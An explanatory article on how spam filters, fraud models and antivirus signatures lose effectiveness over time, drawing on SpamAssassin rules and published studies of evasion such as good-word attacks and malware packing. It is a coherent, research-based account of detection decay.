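# How quickly spam filters, fraud models and antivirus signatures lose effectiveness as opponents adapt

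## Detection rules and what it means for them to decay

Spam filters, antivirus programs and banks' fraud models automatically sort large numbers of messages, files or payments into hostile and harmless. They do this with detection rules, which are fixed tests that a person wrote or a program learned from data. Both kinds of rule are based on past attacks, but spammers, fraudsters and malware authors change what they send, sometimes to get past the rule and sometimes for reasons unrelated to the defender. If nobody revises a rule, it tends to catch a shrinking share of new attacks, and this fall in performance is the rule's decay. Researchers have measured decay for many kinds of detector, but their tests differ so much in design that the figures can seldom be compared directly. The figures are also relevant to the newer question of how long a defence fixed in advance would hold against an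 AI system that adapts faster than people do.

### How SpamAssassin scores a message

Anyone can read the detection rules in SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter from the Apache Software Foundation. Many of them are regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe a set of character strings. In its file of phrase tests, one rule matches a line that begins with "Dear Friend" and another matches the words "100% guaranteed", both regardless of capitalization. Other rules test the headers, the lines above the message text that contain sender and routing information. Each rule has a score. The program adds the scores of all the rules that match a message and marks it as spam if the total reaches a threshold.

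SpamAssassin's threshold for marking a message as spam is usually 5.0. Its manual describes that setting as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user, and recommends around 8.0 or 10.0 for internet providers. For those who insist on deleting spam automatically, it recommends doing so only at scores of 15.0 or above.

Take an invented message:

> Dear Friend, our new herbal tea is 100% guaranteed to help you sleep. Reply to this address for a free sample.

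Suppose its headers are clean and only the two phrase rules match. In SpamAssassin's score file, the greeting is worth 2.683 points and the guarantee 2.699, for a total of 5.382, so the filter marks the message as spam. If the sender replaces "Dear Friend" with "Good morning", the total drops to 2.699 and the message goes through, even though the tea, the promise and the reply address are unchanged. An administrator could catch the new version by lowering the threshold to 2.5, but the filter would then also mark an honest shop's letter about a "100% guaranteed" refund. When a rule starts to miss spam, lowering the threshold usually recovers some detection but also marks more legitimate mail as spam.

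Those two scores apply when SpamAssassin's learned word filter and its lookups in outside databases are both off. For many rules, the file lists four scores, one for each combination of these two tools being on or off. With the word filter on and the lookups off, the original message gets only 1.801 + 2.480 = 4.281 points from its phrases, so it passes unless the word filter adds at least 0.719.

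People write the patterns, but a program sets most of the scores. According to the SpamAssassin wiki, the developers used a genetic algorithm for this in versions up to 3.0.0 and have since used a perceptron, a simple learning method that adjusts weights until their sum separates two classes as well as possible. They aim for roughly one false alarm per 2,500 legitimate messages at the 5.0 threshold. Another SpamAssassin page explains that rules that fire on fewer than 0.01% of messages get a score of zero because there are too few cases for a reliable estimate. A hand-written rule therefore depends on old mail for both its pattern and its score.

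One pattern in SpamAssassin's file of body tests matches a tracking code at the end of a message, and a comment above it reads "the new fashion (as of Jul 5 2002)". The rule was worth 2.026 points in the SpamAssassin 3.3 list and is worth 0.1 in the current development files. The files give no reason for the cut. A developer did explain the cut to another rule, URI_HEX, from 2.8 points to 0.1, noting that it was "performing terribly 6/2019".

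A signature is a narrower kind of detection rule than a hand-written pattern test. It matches a specific pattern taken from a known malicious file or message. SpamAssassin's test string, which administrators mail to themselves to check that the filter is running, shows how exact matching behaves. This long string of arbitrary characters scores 1,000 points, but a copy with one character changed scores nothing. A good signature therefore raises very few false alarms but detects almost nothing beyond the file or message it was copied from.

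A learned classifier works from labelled examples instead of a hand-written list of forbidden phrases. The Bayesian word filters that became popular for spam count how often each word occurs in known spam and legitimate mail, and combine those frequencies into a probability that a new message is spam. The classifier still doesn't change until someone retrains it, so it can decay like the other detection rules.

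### Counting hits and errors

Suppose a rule processes 1,000 messages, of which 400 are spam.

| | Rule flags it | Rule lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Legitimate | 20 | 580 | 600 |

The detection rate, which researchers also call recall, is the share of hostile items that the rule catches: 300 of 400, or 75%. A false alarm is a legitimate item that the rule wrongly flags. There are 20 of them, 3.3% of the legitimate mail. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are hostile: 300 of 320, or 94%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

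F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and comes to 0.83 here. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, which stops a rule from scoring well by brute force. A rule that flagged all 1,000 messages would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 40% and an F1 of only 0.57.

F1 can fall just because spam becomes rarer, so a drop in F1 does not by itself show that spammers have adapted. Suppose the rule keeps its 75% detection rate and 3.3% false alarm rate, but only 40 of the 1,000 messages are spam. It then catches 30 of them and raises 32 false alarms, so precision falls to 48% and F1 to 0.59. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the rule classifies correctly, is an even worse guide, because the rule scores 95.8% here while a rule that never flagged anything would score 96%.

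The share of spam in a person's mail changes over time. Tom Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, compared one archive's spam for 2002 with the legitimate mail he had saved himself in the same weeks, and found that the share of spam would have ranged from about 67% to 99%. In another user's records for a single month, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90%. To see how much this matters for choosing a filter, Fawcett assumed that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed spam message, since a false alarm can lose an important letter and missed spam causes only a moment's irritation. He combined that ratio and the share of spam into one number between 0 and 1 that describes the conditions a filter works under. In that single month the number ranged from 0.04 to 0.47, nearly half of all possible conditions, and over so wide a range the better of two filters can easily become the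 worse one. A detection rate from one month and an F1 score from another are therefore poor evidence of a trend, even when they describe the same filter.

### Drift with and without an opponent

Concept drift is a change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to the right answer, that makes a fixed model less accurate. Much of it happens without an opponent. For example, a model trained on a shop's summer sales will predict its December sales poorly.

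Fawcett complained that researchers treated spam filtering as a static task in which they collected messages, trained a classifier on some of them and tested it on the rest. In a live mail account, the amount of spam, its share of the mail and its content all change over time. To show how the content changed, he took weekly word counts from the 2002 archive and applied a test that other researchers had used to find sudden topics in the news. The test compares a word's count in one week with its weekly average and picks out the weeks in which chance poorly explains the difference. The words "nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" spiked in week 18, when a wave of messages asked for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank account. "Christmas" spiked late in the year, while words such as "free" and "click" came and went throughout. In April 2003, sellers advertised playing cards showing wanted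 Iraqis in so much spam that the *New York Times* reported on it. The campaign soon died down, and few of its characteristic terms remained very useful for predicting spam.

None of those changes requires a spammer to know that filters exist. Fawcett treated the "arms race" with filters as a separate cause. Early spam had predictable subject lines, and simple header tests caught it. As mail programs began to test for those lines, and later for words in the body, spammers broke up the words with stray punctuation and hidden code. According to Fawcett, spammers have a strong interest in making spam look like legitimate mail to a filter, and each improvement in filtering gives them a reason to change again. Concept drift that opponents cause by changing their behaviour in response to the detector is called adversarial drift.

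His evidence for the arms race is weaker than his weekly word counts, which are measurements. He gave persuasive examples of the arms race but no rate. He noted that the field had no agreed metric for drift and no standard dataset for studying it.

Unlike ordinary drift, adversarial drift depends on which detector opponents are trying to get past. For example, a large mail provider might filter messages by their wording, while a laboratory tests a filter that checks routing headers. A spammer whose messages are blocked by the provider will reword them, but he has no reason to change the headers because the laboratory filter doesn't block his mail. The wording may change within weeks while the headers stay the same for years. Testing both filters on that mail would suggest that header rules age slowly, but they might begin to age quickly as soon as the provider installed them.

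Archived spam shows how spammers responded to the filters in use at the time, which usually did not include the filter a researcher tests on the archive years later. The decay measured in such a test may therefore be lower than it would be if spammers were trying to evade that filter. It may also be high because the new filter relies on the same features as the older ones, and those features became less useful as spammers adapted to the older filters.

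Fawcett thought that people who build such systems would have to expect their environment to react. He suggested that defenders might conceal which techniques they use, build deception into them, or deploy new ones more often.

### A half-life for rules

A simple formula puts decay on a common scale. Let p0 be the detection rate at the start. Suppose that a share f of all attacks never changes, and that the rule always catches these. The remainder of what the rule catches, p0 − f, consists of attacks that their senders will sooner or later alter. Suppose also that, of those the rule still catches, the same fraction slips out of its reach every day. The detection rate at time t is then

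p(t) = f + (p0 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life, the time in which the part of the detection rate that can be lost falls by half.

A rule that starts with a 96% detection rate and has a half-life of 30 days loses about 2.3% of the remaining part above its floor, f, each day. By day 60, after two half-lives, a quarter of that part is left. The detection rate is then 96% / 4 = 24% if f = 0, or 20% + 76% / 4 = 39% if f = 20%. The floor matters more over time, and by day 180 the rule catches 1.5% of attacks without a floor and 21% with one.

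A floor of that size is plausible, at least for spam. Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) found in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* that about a fifth of the spam of their day was still of a "classical" type, which even the oldest version of SpamAssassin they tested caught more often than not.

The formula can also be used to calculate a half-life from two measurements, but the result depends on f. Suppose a detector falls from 96% to 60% in 30 days. The half-life is 44 days if f = 0, but 32 days if f = 20%, because the same loss comes out of a smaller losable part. Two measurements are not enough to tell these cases apart, and their forecasts soon diverge. A half-life calculated from a single before-and-after comparison therefore includes a guess about f, even if the guess is unstated.

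The formula is a simplification, useful for comparison with the measurements, and real decay can depart from its curve. Many spammers use the same bulk-mailing software, so one new version could get thousands of them past a rule in a day, and the detection rate would drop suddenly. Opponents can also return to a trick they had abandoned, which would make an old rule more effective again, and the formula does not allow for that. The formula also leaves out false alarms.

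### Frozen tests, and what a fall in detection proves

Researchers usually measure decay with a frozen test. They freeze a detector's rules and threshold on one date, then run it on items that appeared later, scoring each month or year separately. The training data must all predate the test data. If researchers instead shuffle ten years of mail and train a classifier on a random half, it learns from the same campaigns that fill the test half, and the results don't show the decay. Malware researchers often average the scores from successive periods into one number, the Area Under Time.

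Calais Guerra and colleagues tested six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on about 2.2 million messages that spam traps (addresses that exist only to attract spam) had collected between 1998 and 2010. For every release except the newest, the rules it introduced matched fewer features per message after the release date. The researchers had to switch off the rules that consult outside blacklists because copies of some old lists no longer existed. The test could show lost matches but not false alarms, since the archive holds only spam.

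They took the fall as a sign that spammers notice when a filter detects a tactic and at least rely on it less. That is plausible, but the fall alone does not establish it. Every release except the oldest, which had no predecessor to compare with, did best on spam from the year before it came out. Developers write rules from mail they have already seen, so a rule fitted to last year's spam would do best on that spam even if spammers had not reacted to the filter.

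Old spam campaigns also end for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett reports that the Nigerian bank messages declined quickly after police arrested the people behind them, so a rule for their vocabulary would have lost much of its use that season without anyone evading it. The population of senders can change as well. In 2002 many unprotected mail relays came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China, and spam volumes surged around the world. An apparent change in spam can also come from how the mail was collected. One archive that Fawcett considered showed a large drop in mid-2002 because, according to its owner, he had deleted some old mail accounts.

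A rule can also become less accurate because legitimate mail changes. If legitimate shops start opening their emails with "Dear Friend", the rule for that phrase catches as much spam as before, but its false alarms rise and its F1 score falls. If a maintainer responds by cutting the rule's score, the detection rate will fall too, and a chart of that rate would look as though spammers had adapted. A SpamAssassin developer made this kind of correction in May 2021, withdrawing the fixed scores of two rules for bulk-mailing software and noting that users had reported false alarms and that the collections of test mail for those rules were small or nonexistent.

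Attributing a fall to the opponents requires further comparison. One could check whether spammers start selling the same product under a new disguise soon after a rule appears, or whether the tactics that a new release detects decline faster than tactics that no rule covers. Calais Guerra and colleagues did part of this by comparing how common each tactic was before and after a SpamAssassin release began to detect it. Most became rarer, as one would expect in an arms race, but some held steady and a few became more common. A tactic can persist because spammers whose readers use a different filter lose nothing when SpamAssassin adds a rule.

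## How opponents escape a rule

A spammer notices that a filter is stopping his mail, produces a variant, tests whether it passes and, if it does, sends it in bulk. Malware authors and fraudsters go through the same four steps, but the effort and knowledge each step takes depend on the rule.

### The four steps

A spammer needs some signal from the receiving end to notice that his messages are being blocked. Falling sales are a poor signal, because either a dull offer or a good filter can cause them. Error messages from the receiving mail server are more informative, as are web bugs, images that a reader's mail program fetches from the sender's server when the reader opens the message. The spammer can also open an account with the mail provider and see what arrives. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, John Graham-Cumming (2003) observed that spammers already seemed to have noticed POPFile, the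 free spam filter he had written, and to have started responding to it.

To produce a variant, the spammer needs some idea of what the rule tests and of what he can remove without ruining the attack. A program can make many changes easily, but some of them reduce what the attack earns. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assume that every change to a spammer's best sales pitch makes it less effective, and that removing the product's name would probably hurt it more than removing most other words. Similarly, a fraudster who avoids certain purchases with a stolen card lowers his risk but also makes less money.

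Opponents need access to a rule, or a copy of it, to test what gets past it. Anyone can install SpamAssassin and run messages through it in private, which takes only computer time. To test a large provider's filter, a spammer has to send each message and wait for the result, and the provider can study the test messages too.

Opponents need no new information to deploy a variant, but once thousands of copies are in circulation, the defender can collect some and write the next rule.

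### Disguises for words and files

Spammers use obfuscation, which means changing the appearance of a message or program while keeping its effect, to evade filters that match the characters in a word. One method is to replace a letter with a similar-looking digit. Most people understand "V1agra", but basic word-blocking software might not catch it, as Computerworld's *Uh-oh* noted in a report on one of Graham-Cumming's talks. Another method is to break up the word with formatting commands in the message's source code. The mail program doesn't display the commands, so the reader sees the whole word.

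Obfuscation works much less well against a filter that learns from examples. In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) reported that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" one of 0.9998, or odds of about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1. Legitimate senders rarely write "V1agra", so after a few spam messages the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Graham argued that the trick would work only if a spammer were the first to use nearly every misspelling in his message. The gap was wider for Graham than it would be for most people, because much of his legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned the drug by name.

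Malware authors get past antivirus signatures by packing their programs. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a short routine, the stub, which restores the original in memory when the program runs. The file on disk no longer contains the bytes that the signature describes, but the program behaves as it did before. Polymorphism automates this by generating many different-looking copies of the same malicious program, so that a signature taken from one copy doesn't match the next. Defenders can still write a signature for the stub, because every packed copy needs a working one.

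### How added words outweigh the evidence

Against a statistical filter, a spammer can leave the incriminating words in place and add innocent ones. The most common filter of this kind is naive Bayes, so called because it treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, independent of the others. It computes

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over all words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

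and blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Words that are more common in spam raise the score, and words that are more common in legitimate mail lower it.

This example uses an invented advertisement for herbal tea and assumes that half of all mail is spam, so the first term of the score is zero. The filter blocks a message when the odds of spam exceed 100 to 1, a score of 4.61 in natural logarithms.

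| Word | Share of spam with it | Share of legitimate mail with it | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 20% | 4% | 5 | +1.61 |
| guaranteed | 8% | 1% | 8 | +2.08 |
| herbal | 3% | 0.2% | 15 | +2.71 |
| *meeting* (added) | 1% | 4% | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| *attached* (added) | 2% | 6% | 1/3 | −1.10 |

The three original words put the odds of spam at 5 × 8 × 15 = 600 to 1, a score of 6.40, and the filter blocks the message. Adding "meeting" cuts the odds to 150 to 1, but the filter still blocks it. Adding "attached" as well cuts them to 50 to 1, a score of 3.91, and the message passes. The filter still estimates a 98% chance of spam, but its owner set the threshold higher to protect legitimate mail.

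The two words work wherever they appear, even in a meaningless sentence at the bottom of the page. The spammer's difficulty is finding out which words the filter counts as innocent.

### Finding the words

Adding random words to spam rarely gets it past a filter. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) described a 2004 demonstration in which he attacked the spam filter POPFile. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He then put a web bug in each message to learn which copies arrived, and trained a second filter on the random words they contained. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

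He acknowledged that the attack was impractical. It took thousands of messages to learn about one person's filter, and blocking remote images cut off the feedback. Microsoft changed its Outlook Express mail program to block images from strangers by default, which cut off the feedback for many users. Atwood welcomed the change for this reason in *POPFile vs. POPFile*.

The words that worked were also specific to the recipient. In *spam classification breaker*, a discussion of the demonstration on a Python mailing list, one contributor guessed that "Berkshire" and "Marriott" had worked because Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott there. The same words would not work against a stranger's filter. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied in the same discussion that he had also tried an easier source, uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the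 public internet, and that about 40% of them were "pure ham" (ham is legitimate mail). He found this less effective than feedback but still practical.

A filter that serves millions of people is a better target, since one list of words works on all of their accounts. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two such filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first eight days of that month. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

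| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Compares public word counts, without testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words until enough good ones turn up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests further to find the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, perhaps because so many spammers had already used them. Common English words worked, but in most cases a spammer needed more than 1,000 of them. The lists in the first row contain words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam. That row makes the attack look slightly easier than it would be, because a spammer would not know which list to use without testing. Reuters news articles supplied the best list against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where it took 735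 words.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same rate of false alarms, but a spammer who could test messages against it needed far fewer added words to beat it. It gave some words very large weights, and a spammer can find those words by testing. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how long it will stay effective. Lowd and Meek also let both filters block 10% of legitimate mail, partly because users had mislabelled some of the messages. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to beat. A working filter that allows far fewer false alarms might be easier still, though it could also use evidence that added words don't affect.

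Sending test messages is more worthwhile against a larger target. Lowd and Meek reckoned that sending 100,000 is reasonable if it gets 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

They found one defence that worked, which was to retrain the filters on mail that contained the added words. Before retraining, the tested word lists cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%. Afterwards both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. The result covers a single round, with no spammer searching for new words against the retrained filter, and the researchers used test data to choose how heavily to weight the new examples. (Opponents can also try to corrupt the examples a filter learns from, which is a separate problem.)

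*Adversarial Learning* uses the same Hotmail data to examine how many tests a spammer would need to disguise one particular message with nearly the fewest possible changes. For filters that add up word weights, Lowd and Meek proved that the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features, if every change counts equally and the spammer accepts up to twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer doesn't need to work out how the whole filter behaves. In their experiments, the median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 tests, depending on the filter and the word list, and the longest took almost 6.5 million. The number of changes was usually within 17% of the minimum. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy that never got started because swapping words in the body of the message never revealed a word that changed the verdict.

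This kind of search does not work against some rules. If a rule blocks everything except two specific messages and the spammer knows only one of them, he can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of possibilities. Few mail users would accept such a rule, but it shows that filters are easy to escape partly because they have to let so much through.

### The game between spammer and filter

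A defender who knows that spammers will add words can account for this in the filter from the start. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game. The spammer may change any feature of a message, but each change carries a penalty. He looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if that penalty is less than his gain from getting through.

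| | Spam blocked | Spam let through | Legitimate mail let through | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter's owner | 1 | −1 | 1 | −10, −100 or −1,000 |

The herbal tea seller gains 20 if the disguise works, and each added word reduces that gain by 1. He adds "meeting" and "attached", which leaves him with 18. If the disguise had taken more than 20 words, he would have left the message unchanged and accepted the loss.

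The filter's owner makes the next move. For an incoming message x′, a plain naive Bayes filter estimates how often spammers write such a message. The adversary-aware filter estimates how often they would write something else and turn it into x′:

P(x′ | spam, after changes) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would turn into x′

A message that passes the plain filter unaltered also counts toward its own sum. In the tea example, only about one spam message in 5,000 would contain both "meeting" and "attached" by chance (1% × 2%). An advertisement that contains both is therefore much more likely to be a disguised copy of the original, so the adversary-aware filter raises its spam score.

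Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. They trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the remaining tenth, in rotation. With the penalty for a false alarm at 10, the filters missed this many of the 481 spam messages:

| What the spammer may do | Plain naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
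|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The plain filter caught 80% of spam at first, but none once the spammer could add words. The adversary-aware filter caught 81% under the same attack and raised no false alarms in that test, while the plain filter raised two.

The result assumes that the spammer knows the plain filter's every weight, always makes the best possible change and doesn't suspect that the filter has changed in response. Lowd and Meek called all three assumptions unrealistic. Because a rational spammer would never send a blockable message that he could easily disguise, the adversary-aware filter also assigns such a message zero probability of being spam and lets it pass. A careless spammer who changed nothing could therefore get through.

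Ordinary methods for concept drift fall short here because they keep adjusting the model to recent examples without allowing for how each adjustment changes the next batch of mail. Dalvi and colleagues played repeated rounds of the game, with the filter and the spammers responding to each other. Spammers added innocent words, the retrained filter came to treat those words as suspicious, and the spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, so the spammers brought them back, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

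### A packer against VirusTotal

Spam experiments usually leave out the people who maintain the filter. In *Getting Ahead of the Arms Race*, Menéndez, Clark and Barr (2021) tested malware disguises against working antivirus products whose makers could respond. For six months they submitted packed Windows malware to VirusTotal, a web service that then ran 56 antivirus engines on each file, and kept improving their packer in response. They started from UPX, a free packer that many legitimate programs also use. Their detection figure is the median share of engines that flagged a file.

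In the first test, with 200 malicious programs, about 81% of antivirus engines flagged the typical original. Packing with plain UPX lowered this to 51.8%, simple encryption to 30.4%, and padding that made the file's statistics resemble those of harmless software to 12.3%. The drop didn't last, and detection was back up to 29.8% in a test of a more elaborate version of the packer. In a separate test with 500 programs, detection rose from 27% to 33% in three days, and three engines accounted for the whole increase.

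This caused false alarms. The researchers took 200 harmless programs that no engine had flagged, packed them with plain UPX and submitted them again. The typical packed program set off 2% of the engines, and a quarter of the programs set off 7% or more. Two days later the 7% figure had fallen to 5%, which suggests that some engine makers had withdrawn a signature that was too broad.

Menéndez and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new variants from the most successful old ones, to choose the packer's settings based on VirusTotal's verdicts. It could try up to 1,000 variants of each program. The median detection rate fell from 21.8% in the first, random generation to 19.6% for the best variants. The paper's summary gives a much larger drop, from 51.8% to 19.6%, but that starts from plain UPX in the opening test and includes months of human redesign. On these figures, human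 redesign accounted for most of the drop and the automated search for about two percentage points.

The researchers may well be right that evasion is cheaper than detection, but their experiment doesn't establish it, because they didn't measure either side's costs. They spent six months and went through several versions of the packer. The three engines that improved did so in three days, but nobody outside those companies knows how much labour that took. By the end, 25 engines caught at most a fifth of the variants, while four still caught between 60% and 65%, so whether evasion is cheaper may depend on which product an attacker has to beat.

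A better argument for their claim is that the two sides work under different constraints. An attacker can use a new packing trick on all his malicious programs without caring how it affects other people's software. The defender has to catch the trick without flagging harmless programs that use the same packer. But testing also constrains the attacker. VirusTotal accepted four files a minute from one internet address, so testing 1,000 variants of one program from one machine would take more than four hours, and each submission may help antivirus makers write a signature.

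### Features that opponents can't give up

Evasion may not always succeed, because an attack needs some of the features that give it away. Graham asked how anyone could write a mortgage advertisement without "refinance", "lenders" or "mortgage", words to which his filter gave spam probabilities between 0.96 and 0.9995. He expected rewording to be the only trick that would work, but thought it would take so much labour that many spammers would give up. Their software could misspell words but couldn't rewrite a pitch, which he wrote would take AI.

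Graham expected the contest between spammers and filters to center on links. About 95% of the spam he received contained a web address, because the buyer has to reach the seller somehow. Some spammers had cut their messages to a line of plain text and a link, and these made up most of the 0.3% of spam that his filter missed. He saw this as a setback for spammers, because each extra step between the reader and the sales pitch lowers the response. His evidence comes from one unusual mailbox in 2003, however, and the need for a link makes some rules harder to escape than others. A spammer can register a new address whenever a filter blocks the old one. It is harder to escape a filter that checks what the linked site sells, as one filter author's already did in doubtful cases.

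The synonym test by Dalvi and colleagues gives a rough measure of this protection. When the spammer could add words, plain naive Bayes caught none of the 481 messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, it still caught 73, or 15%, because no permitted set of changes could disguise them. The same filter therefore has a floor of zero in the half-life formula against added words and 15% against synonyms, so the floor depends on what opponents can change as well as on the rule.

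The antivirus engines also relied on the stub, the code that unpacks the program. Menéndez and colleagues took 1,000 of the variants that engines caught most often and blanked out parts of each file to see which ones had triggered detection. Without the stub, detection fell from 57.1% to 20.5%. An attacker can't delete the stub, because the program would no longer unpack. He can rewrite it, but then the engines' makers can look for the new version.

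### How fast an opponent can escape

The time needed to escape a rule is roughly the time to notice the failure, plus the number of variants tried multiplied by the time to make and test each one, plus the time to deploy the one that works. Feedback on what gets through affects most of this sum. Suppose a spammer runs the 3,083 tests of the simpler word search one after another. With a private copy of the filter and one test per second, he finishes in 51 minutes. If he has to send real mail and wait a minute for each result, he needs about two days, and the search for the best words would take 43 days at the same rate. Using several test accounts would shorten this. If the defender retrains the filter before the search ends, some of the results will come from the old version.

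The detail in the feedback matters as much as its speed. Graham-Cumming learned almost nothing from the great majority of his messages because he couldn't tell whether a blocked message had come close to passing. Lowd and Meek's search used far fewer tests because it began with a message so near the threshold that one good word could change the verdict. VirusTotal gives verdicts from dozens of engines, so an attacker can see that a change has helped even when most of them still flag the file.

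Producing a variant can take almost no effort, as when a program adds a word, or months of work, as when researchers redesign a packer. Automation saves effort only on changes that someone has already programmed, which may be why the genetic search added so little to the large gains from the redesigns.

Finally, how quickly opponents escape depends on how much of the attack the rule constrains. A signature for one file matches only the bytes of that file, so repacking defeats it at once. A rule that tests for something the attack needs leaves the opponent fewer variants to try, and each does more damage to his sales or code. Defenders can't always choose such a rule, because legitimate senders and programmers often need the same things. For example, shops put links in their mail, and software companies pack their programs with UPX.

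## Spam: how hand-written rules aged over twelve years

SpamAssassin's developers keep their old releases online, so anyone can run a filter from 2002 on mail from 2010. Calais Guerra and colleagues tested six releases on spam up to February 2010 and found that many individual rules lost most of their use within a few years. Their test shows less clearly how fast a whole filter declined and how much of the decline spammers caused.

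### Which release fitted which year's spam

For each message, the researchers counted how many of each release's rules matched and called the release with the most matching rules the best match. Ranking by total score gave similar results. Release 3.2.0, which the paper dates to January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of spam from 2006 but less than 30% of spam from 2007. The researchers conclude that spammers quickly abandoned their 2006 tactics once the release was out.

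That drop is not a fall in the detection rate, because release 3.2.0 could lose first place without missing any more spam. If a message matches nine rules in release 3.2.0 and ten in release 3.3.0, the newer release counts as the best match, even though both filters may block the message. Release 3.3.0 would also have been the best match for a few earlier years, though not for 2006.

Apache SpamAssassin's news page lists 2 May 2007 as the release date of version 3.2.0, so the release could not have affected anyone in the first third of that year.

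The archive itself may explain part of the drop. In *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013), Wang, Irani and Pu used a later copy of the same archive and asked why its volume spiked in 2006. The archive's owner, Bruce Guenter, said one of his spam traps had a wild-card address, which accepts mail for any name at a domain. It received more and more spam, most of it duplicates, and he disabled it after 2006. Calais Guerra and colleagues noticed that the 2006 spam had "some peculiarities" that soon vanished. Thousands of copies from one trap could have produced those peculiarities, and closing the trap would have removed them even if spammers hadn't changed their methods.

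Some old tactics lasted much longer. Rules introduced in the 2002 release matched spam for longer than later ones, and their matches declined more slowly. In the first two months of 2010, release 3.3.0 was the best match for 60% of spam, release 3.2.0 for more than 15%, and each of the four older releases for about 10%. These shares total more than 100%, so they are either rough or include ties. The researchers suggest that some spammers were still using old bulk-mailing software, while others still believed the old tricks worked.

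### How long the developers kept a rule

The paper also lists how many rules each release added and removed, which makes it possible to calculate how long rules stayed in the filter. Release 2.43 had 655 rules, and 308 of them were still there in release 2.64, which the paper dates nine months later. If rules leave at a constant rate and none is permanent, the half-life is

h = t / log2(rules at the start / rules kept) = 9 / log2(655/308) = 9 / 1.09 ≈ 8 months

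The half-lives below were calculated from the paper's counts and do not appear in the paper. The paper's dates differ from the project's own, so the table gives results for both sets of dates.

| Releases compared | Rules at the start | Rules kept | Half-life, paper's dates | Half-life, project's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.43 to 2.64 | 655 | 308 (47%) | 8 months (9-month gap) | 10 months (11-month gap) |
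| 2.64 to 3.0.0 | 591 | 276 (47%) | 10 months (11-month gap) | 11 months (12-month gap) |
| 3.0.0 to 3.1.0 | 463 | 341 (74%) | 27 months (12-month gap) | 27 months (12-month gap) |
| 3.1.0 to 3.2.0 | 500 | 269 (54%) | 21 months (19-month gap) | 22 months (20-month gap) |
| 3.2.0 to 3.3.0 | 636 | 383 (60%) | 40 months (29-month gap) | 45 months (33-month gap) |

The project's dates come from its news page and from Apache SpamAssassin's *Partial Release History*. The table treats the rules in release 2.64 as dating from September 2003, when the developers released version 2.60, the first of that series, according to the SpamAssassin news archive. Release 2.64 came out in August 2004, but a developer quoted in *SpamAssassin 2.64 is released!* (Chan, 2004) said its main purpose was to fix a security problem.

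Longer gaps between releases may explain much of the apparent fourfold increase, on these figures, in how long rules lasted between the beginning and the end of the decade. The share of rules that survived a gap depended little on its length. About 47% survived gaps of about a year, and 60% survived a gap of almost three years. If half of all new rules failed within months and the other half lasted indefinitely, half would survive a gap of either one year or three. The formula would then give half-lives of 12 and 36 months for rules that aged in exactly the same way.

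*Spam Construction Trends* provides a partial check on the table's half-life of 22 months. Irwin and Friedman counted 795 tests in the 3.1 series, of which 383 (48%) remained in the 3.2 series. This gives a similar half-life of about 19 months.

A rule's removal is only a proxy for its loss of effectiveness. Developers may drop a rule because it raises false alarms or because a newer rule covers the same spam, and they may keep a useless rule because it does no harm. In May 2003 they cut back their "nice rules", which subtracted points from messages that looked legitimate, because spammers had learned to imitate the signs of legitimacy and were getting negative scores. This change shows that spammers had adapted, but it can't be used to measure a fall in the detection rate because the nice rules had never caught spam.

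A rule can also fail without spammers adapting. SpamAssassin releases 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 contained a rule that treated dates in 2010 or later as suspicious. On 1 January 2010 it began to match most incoming mail, adding as many as 3.6 points to each message's spam score. This could leave a legitimate message only 1.4 points below the usual spam threshold. The developers published a corrected rule.

### Tactics that died out and tactics that spread

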